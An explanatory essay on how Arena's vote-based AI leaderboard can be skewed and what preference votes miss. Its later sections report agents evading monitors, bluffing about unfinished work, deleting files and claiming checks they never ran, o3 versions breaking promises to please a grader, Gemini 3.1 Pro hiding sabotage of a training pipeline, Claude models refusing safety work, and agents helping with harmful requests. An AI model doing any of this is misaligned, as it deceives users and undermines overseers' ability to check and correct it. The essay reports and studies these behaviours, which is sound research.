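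In practice, the versions usually differ. Suppose their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10. The best of ten would appear about 34 points above the average version, and only about 7 of those points would be luck. The rest would reflect a real difference in how much voters like it. Cohere's researchers saw a similar gap when they submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in the company's own tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

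Arena regards the real part of the gain as a benefit, since a good evaluation should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the version Arena's voters like most also suits the company's users best. But a company that tests 27 versions can choose the one most popular on Arena, while a university that submits a single model can't. The team found no private tests by academic groups. Arena replies that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025.

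Votes collected after a model's release reduce the part of the gain that is due to luck. If Arena adds 1,200 new votes to the 1,200 that produced the 15-point advantage, the advantage falls to about 8 points, and after 10,800 new votes it is less than 2. The rest of the gain remains, because voters do prefer the chosen version.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1417, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". This version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the downloadable model was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena answers.

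Within days, Arena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons so that people could judge its answers for themselves, and promised to rate the version Meta had released.

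Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with all kinds of versions and that the Llama 4 version on Arena was optimised for chat. Despite its headline, the article notes that no rule specifically banned customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental" there. Readers couldn't tell from the label that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download.

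Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the released Maverick ranked below several models on Arena that were already months old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The votes for the experimental version were probably sincere, though Arena's later adjustment for tone, emoji and formatting suggests that these accounted for part of its appeal. The mistake was to treat its score as evidence about the released model, which was less popular. The difference between the two shows how much a company can raise its rating by customising a model for voters.

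### Who gets the data

Developers can also use Arena's data to train models that its voters will like. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt that users send to that model. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model.

Companies also receive more data if they test more versions or if Arena shows their models more often. In early 2025, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Part of this gap comes from an earlier LMArena policy that gave the ten top-ranked models three times the usual chance of appearing. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

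Cohere's team estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena disputed a claim that open models had received only 8.8%, and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The team's published estimates are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose developers keep other parts, such as the training data, private. Together these add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

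To find out how useful the data is, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, and also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
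| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The model had learned to answer prompts like Arena's in a way the judge preferred, without gaining general knowledge. Arena objects that the experiment used no human votes, so it doesn't show that a model's actual rating would rise as much. The objection is fair, although Arena-Hard usually ranks models much as Arena does when they differ widely in strength.

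Some of the benefit might come from repeated prompts. The researchers found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. But most prompts were new, so a model would mainly have to learn what Arena's users typically ask and which answers they like. For a developer whose customers ask similar things, training on this data is a sensible way to improve the product. If its customers ask different things, the model's rating could rise without any benefit to them.

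Retiring models can also distort the ranking. By the team's count, Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its old votes while the mix of prompts changes. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was unusually good at Russian but retired in 2023 would have missed votes that could have raised its rating. About 88% of open models had been retired, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

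### What Arena changed

Arena denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. It pointed out that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since LMSYS (2024) first published them on 1 March 2024. However, it promised to state explicitly in future that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing rules hadn't made this clear.

The current policy does include this, along with several other changes. If Arena tested a model before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena proposed this only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once, and set the number of fresh votes at 2,000. The current rule covers every model tested before release but doesn't specify how many votes are needed. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

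Other rules address the Maverick problem. The ranking includes only models that the public can use now or will be able to use soon. A developer that wants a score before the full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules would have kept Maverick's experimental version out of the ranking unless Meta had released it.

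Arena didn't adopt the two recommendations that would have done most to prevent selection. The Cohere-led team wanted it to publish the score of every private test and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, for example to three. Arena still gives the results of private tests only to the developer, who can withdraw a version before the test is finished. The only limit on the number of versions is the site's capacity.

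The rules on how often models appear have become less specific. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) said the site might show new and leading models more often. The current version mentions only adjustments for the integrity of the ranking and "overall user experience". Arena's weighting can correct the ratings for unequal numbers of votes, but some developers still have the extra prompts they received.

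### Arena's paying customers

Arena sells developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Annualised revenue from these analyses rose from $30 million in January 2026 to more than $100 million by October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The Next Web reports that customers pay for what they use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur.

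Arena has an indirect conflict of interest. It decides whether to limit private tests or require their results to be published, and it earns money from some of the developers that would not welcome such rules. None of the disputes above involves a claim that Arena sells places in its ranking.

Arena's main safeguard is openness. It publishes some of the votes and the software that calculates the ratings, and since July 2025 it has kept a public log of changes to its method. Arena says this lets anyone audit the ranking. Outsiders can check the calculation on the published votes, but they can't check whether the unpublished votes would give the same order, or how many versions a company tested before choosing one to release.

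## Whether people prefer the answers that serve them

Even when every voter is sincere and no developer has tuned a model for Arena, a vote records only what someone liked soon after asking. A tenant who wants a deposit back may enjoy reading that the landlord is a crook and that any court would agree. The tenant usually votes before finding out whether the answer helps, which depends on whether it is true and on what the tenant does next.

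### Agreement with the user in Arena's votes

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A common explanation is that models learn it from people's choices between answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three collections of such choices. One came from Arena and one from Anthropic's crowdworkers. The third was Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study differences in values, in which people in five countries chose among four answers.

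Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so the researchers, who work at Meta, selected 41,783 examples in which the user had made a claim, and used a language model to judge whether each claim was sound. The same model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for an explicit endorsement. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgment of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched that of the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

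The table compares the answer people chose with the one they didn't. The gap, in percentage points, is the share of choices in which the chosen answer agreed more minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Source of the choices | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap | Gap when the user's moral claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
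| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

When two answers on Arena differed in how much they agreed with the user, voters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Some of this preference is deserved, because an answer that disagrees with a correct factual claim is wrong. The gap for such claims was 14.2 points.

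The gap of 23.4 points is harder to excuse. It covers claims about morality or personal relationships that the grader considered wrong, and means voters chose the more agreeable answer at least 62% of the time when the two differed. Arena's gap also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, so its voters seem to favour agreement more strongly in some of the cases where it can do more harm.

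The figures for particular kinds of claim are less certain than the overall ones. The researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group that small could have a margin of error of up to 19 points. With that margin, Arena's 23.4 would still be above zero, but Community Alignment's −2.3 might not differ from zero. The two answers on Arena also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won for another reason, such as better writing.

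As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of conversations contain a claim, and one of two otherwise equal models is the more agreeable whenever they differ. If agreement itself causes the whole 8.6-point gap, that model's expected score rises to about 51.1%, a lead of 7 or 8 rating points. This is too little to lift a weak model to the top of the ranking, but it could easily reorder the closely matched models there.

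Community Alignment's small gap suggests that people don't always favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that Arena's voters pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's participants may think more explicitly about values. The collections also differ in their participants, prompts and models, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

Using an LLM judge instead of voters might not solve the problem. The same researchers had a language model write marking criteria for 20 appealing values. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small Llama model trained to satisfy such criteria agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% when the criteria rewarded the opposite of each value. The difference was modest, even though the researchers had picked the values because they expected them to encourage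 sycophancy.

### How agreeable advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who like agreeable advice benefit from it, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the original poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team's 2025 preprint of the same title gives the chatbot's hidden instructions. One version of GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable",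 and the other had to treat them as the opposite.

People who got the agreeable advice felt 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the real ones. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing, respectively, to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

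Yet participants rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more likely to say they would use it again, by 13% in the real conflicts. Many also called it "objective" or "fair", about as often as other participants said this of the critical chatbot. A voter who wants impartial advice could therefore choose the flattering answer without noticing the flattery.

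The experiments compared an adviser that took the participant's side with a critical one, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they included no neutral adviser. Participants may have disliked harsh criticism more than they liked agreement. In the real conflicts, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the participants who became more convinced they were right may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because forum users had already judged who was at fault, though not everyone shares their norms.

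Each participant also saw only one adviser, while an Arena voter sees two answers together, and a critical answer might make voters suspicious of the flattering one. But the votes on mistaken moral claims suggest that people often choose the more agreeable answer even when they see both.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, its main model at the time, on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

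The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests. The company also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the model. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include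 a test for sycophancy. The company followed the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

Fixed benchmarks and user preferences both missed the problem before the release, so the episode isn't a reason to replace one with the other. OpenAI saw that something was wrong after only a weekend of wider use, partly from a kind of user feedback that the earlier averages hadn't captured. OpenAI gives no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update, or whether they preferred it in direct comparisons or only gave it more thumbs-up ratings.

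OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same events, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

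OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found such an effect in all 14 models they tested. When they put a paragraph about an invented user directly before that user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. Votes on new conversations, in which neither model has any information about the user, can't measure how a model will behave when it has that information.

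### Approval and correctness

For questions with a right answer, researchers can check whether training on people's preferences makes a model more correct or only more convincing. In the best-known attempt, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. In one version, they used a reward model trained on Arena's votes.

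The researchers then paid people to judge the models' work. For the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to read the story and the model's argument and decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

After the model was trained with the Arena-based reward model, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of its story answers, although it was hardly more often correct. They accepted wrong answers 70% of the time, up from 47%. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness, and the share of the students' judgements that were wrong rose from 31% to 46%. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

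A later attempt to reproduce part of this work casts doubt on what caused its results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and could raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

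Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories for both models. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, it learned little, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. However, they reran only one of the two story experiments and didn't have people judge the results. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

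*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they hid the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long texts either. The second point is reasonable for many Arena votes, since few voters will read a long contract before judging two summaries of it. But the original experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Together, the two studies suggest that training on preferences can reward correct answers when the judge has the relevant material and persuasive ones when the judge doesn't.

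### Preference and time saved

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so preferences might be more reliable for code. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many programming tasks as they could. Some worked alone, while others had a model that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

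The researchers measured preference by how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, and also asked how helpful the model was. The first two columns below cover suggestions during typing, while the task times also include people who used the chat. People without a model took about 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness out of 10 | Time per task, compared with no model |
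|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds more |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds less |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds less |

The larger CodeLlama model seems to have saved people time, yet they liked it less than the smaller one, which saved none. Participants complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language. In the chat version, it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models. These faults evidently wasted less time than the useful suggestions saved.

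With only 25 to 35 people using each model, the reversal could be due to chance. Neither the difference between 5% and 9% nor the saving of 64 seconds is statistically significant. The clearest evidence comes from the chat version, where people with the larger CodeLlama finished tasks 23% faster than people with the smaller one (95% interval from 3% to 39%) but didn't copy its code more often. The study therefore provides some evidence that people don't always prefer the model that makes them more productive, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

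Scores on HumanEval, a fixed benchmark of programming problems, were better at predicting which model would be more useful to people than at predicting the size of the difference. The chat version of the larger CodeLlama scored 19% higher than that of the smaller one. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but people who used it were only 8% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

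Programmers can test code, but that doesn't tell them how long the task would have taken with a different assistant. Nobody in this study compared two models. Arena voters do, so their votes might be a better measure, but they don't usually finish the same job with both. Programmers also often accept a suggestion just to look at it, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues found it more useful to look at whether accepted code stayed unchanged. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama was more likely than code from the smaller CodeLlama to remain unchanged up to a minute later, which fits the time savings.

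### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* why an early rating can reward a false answer. When users rate advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their prediction. A rating given after the outcome depends on what happened.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the sets in the shop has it. Buying a suitable set is worth 1 to the customer, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. A chatbot falsely says that one set has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. The purchase then seems to be worth

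0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

An honest chatbot would say that no set is suitable, and the customer would buy nothing, which is worth 0. The lie therefore gets the better rating at first. Once the customer has the television at home, the lie turns out to be worth −1, and the honest answer gets the better rating.

The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model as shopping assistants. One was trained on feedback given straight after the conversation, and the other on feedback given after the judge had learned more about the purchase. For both versions, a larger language model played the customer and the judge and simulated the outcomes. Simulated outcomes can be wrong, but if the simulation ignores the assistant's claims, the assistant can't increase its reward by making false ones.

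They then tested both versions on 200 people. Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. They decided whether to buy and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and could keep or return it. All participants gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
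|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings did not show which assistant was better for its users. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback, initial satisfaction also had no clear link to how good their decision was.

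The experiment deliberately prevented participants from checking what the assistant told them, whereas a real customer could look up the resolution. Participants also used only one assistant each. If they had seen both, the conflicting claims about whether a set had 8K might have prompted them to check. The result applies best to advice about facts that a user can't easily verify before acting, such as the tenant's chances in court.

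### When an immediate vote is a fair proxy

Users get the full benefit of some answers as soon as they read them. If someone asks for a limerick for a friend's birthday, their enjoyment is most of what matters, and they know the friend better than any expert. The same is true of the tone of the tenant's email. For these requests, an immediate vote is probably the best evidence available, although habits such as a preference for longer answers can still bias it.

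A vote is also a fair proxy when the user tests the answer before voting. Users can check whether a spreadsheet formula gives the right total, for example, and many of Arena's prompts concern programming, where a test is often possible. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, ten students who could run the programs, had ten minutes and were paid for correct judgments still misjudged nearly a third of the programs the model wrote before RLHF. They wrote only two or three simple tests per program, and Arena doesn't require its voters to run anything.

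For other requests, a site could show voters the evidence, for example by highlighting the contract passage that supports each summary or the page behind each citation. The improvement that Chandna and colleagues got by supplying the full stories is encouraging, but the judge in their experiment was a reward model. People have limited patience for long texts, so they would need the evidence in a form short enough to read.

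Domain experts can recognise some errors without help. Researchers voting on SciArena preferred relevant citations, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its user tests had missed. But experts like long, structured answers nearly as much as other people do, and they don't know what a particular user needs. They are most useful for judging whether advice is correct, while users can better judge whether it answers their question.

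Arena could also ask voters again a week later. This would work well for the tenant's email, because by then the landlord may have paid or refused. Voters who come back may differ from those who don't, so the site would have to invite a random sample and persuade most of them to reply.

Asking users about advice later helps only if they learn how things turned out. Someone who takes flattering advice and never apologises to a friend may lose the friendship without connecting the loss to the chatbot. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people planned to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to repair a relationship, so long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight heavily, could also favour sycophancy. To evaluate personal advice, researchers would have to track what people do after receiving it, and perhaps also ask others affected, such as the friend.

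## Whether votes can reveal conduct the voter does not see

Asking voters again after a week would expose some bad advice, but only if they could see what had gone wrong. Suppose two models write the same email to the tenant's landlord. Given access to the tenant's mailbox, one model would ask before sending the email, while the other would send it immediately and delete the landlord's earlier messages to tidy up. On Arena, the tenant sees two identical drafts and has no reason to prefer either model.

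### Two models with the same rating

The chance that model A wins a vote is some function of what the voter sees,

P(A wins) = f(p, a, b),

where p is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, and f averages over voters. Now take another model that would answer every prompt on the site as A does. It has the same chance as A of beating any opponent, so with enough votes the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same rating. What they do on other prompts, or with access to a mailbox, doesn't enter the formula. More votes make the rating more precise but can't separate the two models.

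Votes can still be evidence about unseen conduct if the two are correlated. A doctor can't see a patient's arteries but learns something about them from blood pressure. Inferring alignment from votes assumes that models whose answers people like also tend to behave well out of sight. Suppose half of all models are aligned, and a model has a 20% chance of reaching Arena's top ten if it is aligned and a 10% chance if it isn't. On average, two thirds of the top ten would then be aligned. If both chances were 10%, the share would stay at one half and the ranking would be no evidence of alignment. If misaligned models were better at pleasing voters, a high rank would be evidence of misalignment.

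Votes on chats may give some indication of conduct that voters don't see. A model that ignores instructions in a chat, where voters can notice, will probably also ignore some when it works as an agent. Votes are a weaker guide to conduct that requires something most chats don't offer, such as access to files, and to conduct that the model conceals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to deceive. The catalogue contains only incidents that someone discovered, so it can't show how common either behaviour is.

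### A failure in one session out of a hundred

Even misconduct in plain view hardly affects a rating if it is rare. Suppose a model would otherwise win half its votes, but in 1% of sessions it takes an action that the user didn't authorise. The voter notices every time, and the model loses every such vote. Its win rate is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 49.5%,

and its rating falls by

400 × log₁₀(0.505 / 0.495) ≈ 3.5 points.

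In the September 2026 ranking reproduced by IT之家, the top two models had margins of error of ±5 and ±4 points. Only one of the top ten, Claude Opus 4.6 with 76,015 votes, had a margin below 3.5 points. Even a smaller margin wouldn't reveal the failures, because nobody knows what rating the model would have had without them, and slightly shorter answers could lower its rating just as much.

A model like this one loses roughly 347 points times the share of sessions in which voters notice a failure and punish it. If they notice only one failure in ten, it loses about a third of a point. The model could even gain points, because an agent that ignores a restriction may finish a job that a more careful one would have to leave unfinished. If voters liked the result and the model won 70% of the votes in those sessions, its overall win rate would be 50.2% and its rating would rise by about 1.4 points.

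A rate of 1% is plausible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions, and reports severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% of them, meaning that the agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. The agent severely oversold its own work in 1.8% of sessions. If voters had noticed and punished every case of monitor evasion, the agent's rating would have fallen by about 7 points. But users are likely to miss many of these cases, since weaker monitoring and exaggerated reports both make faults harder to find.

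### Arena's Alignment Index

The records behind Arena's agent rankings include the commands an agent ran as well as its replies. The site assigns models to sessions at random, so differences in results don't come from one model getting easier users. It compares each model's average result with what a random choice of models would achieve.

When Arena launched the overall agent ranking in June 2026, it combined five signals:

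- whether the user finally approved or disapproved of the work
- whether the user praised it more than they complained
- whether the user accepted the agent's corrections
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist

The first three depend on the user's reaction, so an agent can do well on them by misleading the user. If it presents unfinished work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing", and the user believes it, the user may approve and praise the work. In Arena's data, agents bluffed less often than they simply left part of a job undone, but Arena considers bluffing more consequential.

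The Alignment Index, launched on 8 October, measures misconduct rather than approval. According to IT之家, its three signals are unrequested actions, wrong attributions and false claims to have finished a task. Arena reports that newer generations of models score better, but that even leading ones sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran.

Counting failures directly takes far less data than measuring them through votes. If Arena spread the index's 90,000 sessions evenly across its 27 models, each model would have about 3,300. A failure that occurs in 1% of sessions would then appear about 33 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about a third of a percentage point either way, provided that Arena recognises the failures correctly. These failures might lower a model's score by 3.5 rating points. With votes, it would take about 38,000 comparisons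 against evenly matched opponents, with no ties, just to bring the margin of error down to that size.

The index also ranked models differently from the votes. In its preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. In the vote-based text ranking about a month earlier, Claude Fable 5 was first, and Anthropic had seven of the top ten models while OpenAI had none. Conduct may not be the whole explanation, because the rankings cover different models and the index concerns agents rather than conversations.

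Agent rankings allow a closer comparison. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which counts users' praise and complaints among its signals, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 second of 69 on 22 November, with 1,380 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol thirteenth, with 1,241. Claude also scored 20.35% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 13.72% in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, which gives overall agent scores. Yet Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol first among the Alignment Index's highest scorers, and it probably ranked above Claude there. The agent that did better with users therefore probably had the worse record of conduct. But Claude Opus 5.5 did well on all these measures, so approval and good conduct may still tend to go together across the 27 models.

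A good score on the index is also ambiguous. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, separates ordinary errors, such as accidentally giving false information, from strategic misalignment, such as concealing information or exploiting a loophole to reach a goal. A wrong attribution may be an ordinary error, so a model could improve on that signal by becoming more accurate without becoming more willing to respect a user's limits. The deleted files are more worrying, but an agent can also delete a file because it misunderstood the request.

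### Models that side with the grader

A model might also behave well because it expects someone to grade its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. An automated grader provided the training scores, and none of these versions had received safety training.

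When the grader rewards what a model's developers intend, watching the model work can't show whether it is following the grader or the developers' intentions, because both lead to the same behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that follows only the leadership's preferences should be honest in the first case and finish the task in the second, while a model that follows the grader should do the opposite.

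Both copies then faced coding tasks in which they had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended much more on what it predicted the grader would reward. It could be very honest, but mainly when it predicted a reward for honesty. This choice was often explicit in its written reasoning.

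The same pattern appeared in choices with no moral importance, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact expression in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly chose the style the documents described as the grader's preference over the one described as the users' or developers' preference. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two parties other than the grader, the models' tendency to favor one over the other changed little during training, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. However, the strength of the trend varied between tasks, and a finished product with safety training might behave differently.

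Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues' argument applies to any score that comes from approval, though they didn't study Arena's voters. A model that has learned to work out what its judge wants should do well with voters too. Its rating might equal that of a model that pursues the user's actual goal, and the two models would behave differently only when the judge was absent or easy to fool. When nobody is judging, seeking approval no longer keeps a model's behavior in line with what its developers intended. Sycophancy is a visible form of this problem, since a voter can read the flattering answer.

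People dispute how far this describes models in daily use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that a model which always pursued the grader's approval would be untrustworthy and very annoying to use, and would waste time on strategies that make sense only in training. It adds that most people's experience of chatbots isn't like that. Another participant in the discussion replies that their own experience, and that of others, is closer to the worrying behavior described. Both sides rely partly on users' impressions, which, like votes, miss conduct that users don't see.

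Højmark and colleagues offer a possible reconciliation by treating approval-seeking as something that can vary with the situation. In ordinary chat, a model might rely on habits that satisfy users, but think explicitly about graders during agentic tasks that resemble its training. If so, Arena's chat votes would come from the setting where the problem is least likely to appear.

### Creating the opportunity for misconduct

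Scenario tests place a model in a constructed situation where it could misbehave. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that an alignment test has to establish what a model will do when it has the opportunity, whereas a capability test measures what it can do. *Pressure Reveals Character* uses such scenarios to test 37 kinds of behaviour. The scenarios run over several turns because some models that resist a single bad request give in later. The assessments are graded rather than pass or fail.

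Some scenarios concern sabotage, which is designed to look normal to the user. In one test by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on an AI training pipeline. It replaced values that the experiment needed with zeros and let the training run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when asked directly. A voter comparing its final report with an honest one would probably have seen two reports of successful runs.

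*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) looked for similar conduct in four leading models working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two Claude models frequently refused some of the safety work. An open refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher knows the work hasn't been done.

If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs of a scenario, its true rate of misconduct in that scenario could still be as high as about 1%. The runs also provide no direct evidence about situations that the researchers didn't think to construct.

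Arena's first safety ranking for agents, published on 3 December 2026, uses requests from real conversations to make the situations less artificial. 凤凰网科技, the technology section of a Chinese news site, reports that Arena searched 180,000 conversations and picked 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy. It ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection or real accounts. Other models then judged whether the agent had helped.

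On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate, at 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. When each request was tried five times, the agents complied at least once with an average of 28.8% of requests. If every request had an independent 15% chance of success on each attempt, that figure would have been about 56%. The lower figure suggests that agents reliably refuse many requests and are vulnerable to a smaller set.

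In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before refusing, so someone who read only its final reply would have seen a refusal. Agents that started by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words.

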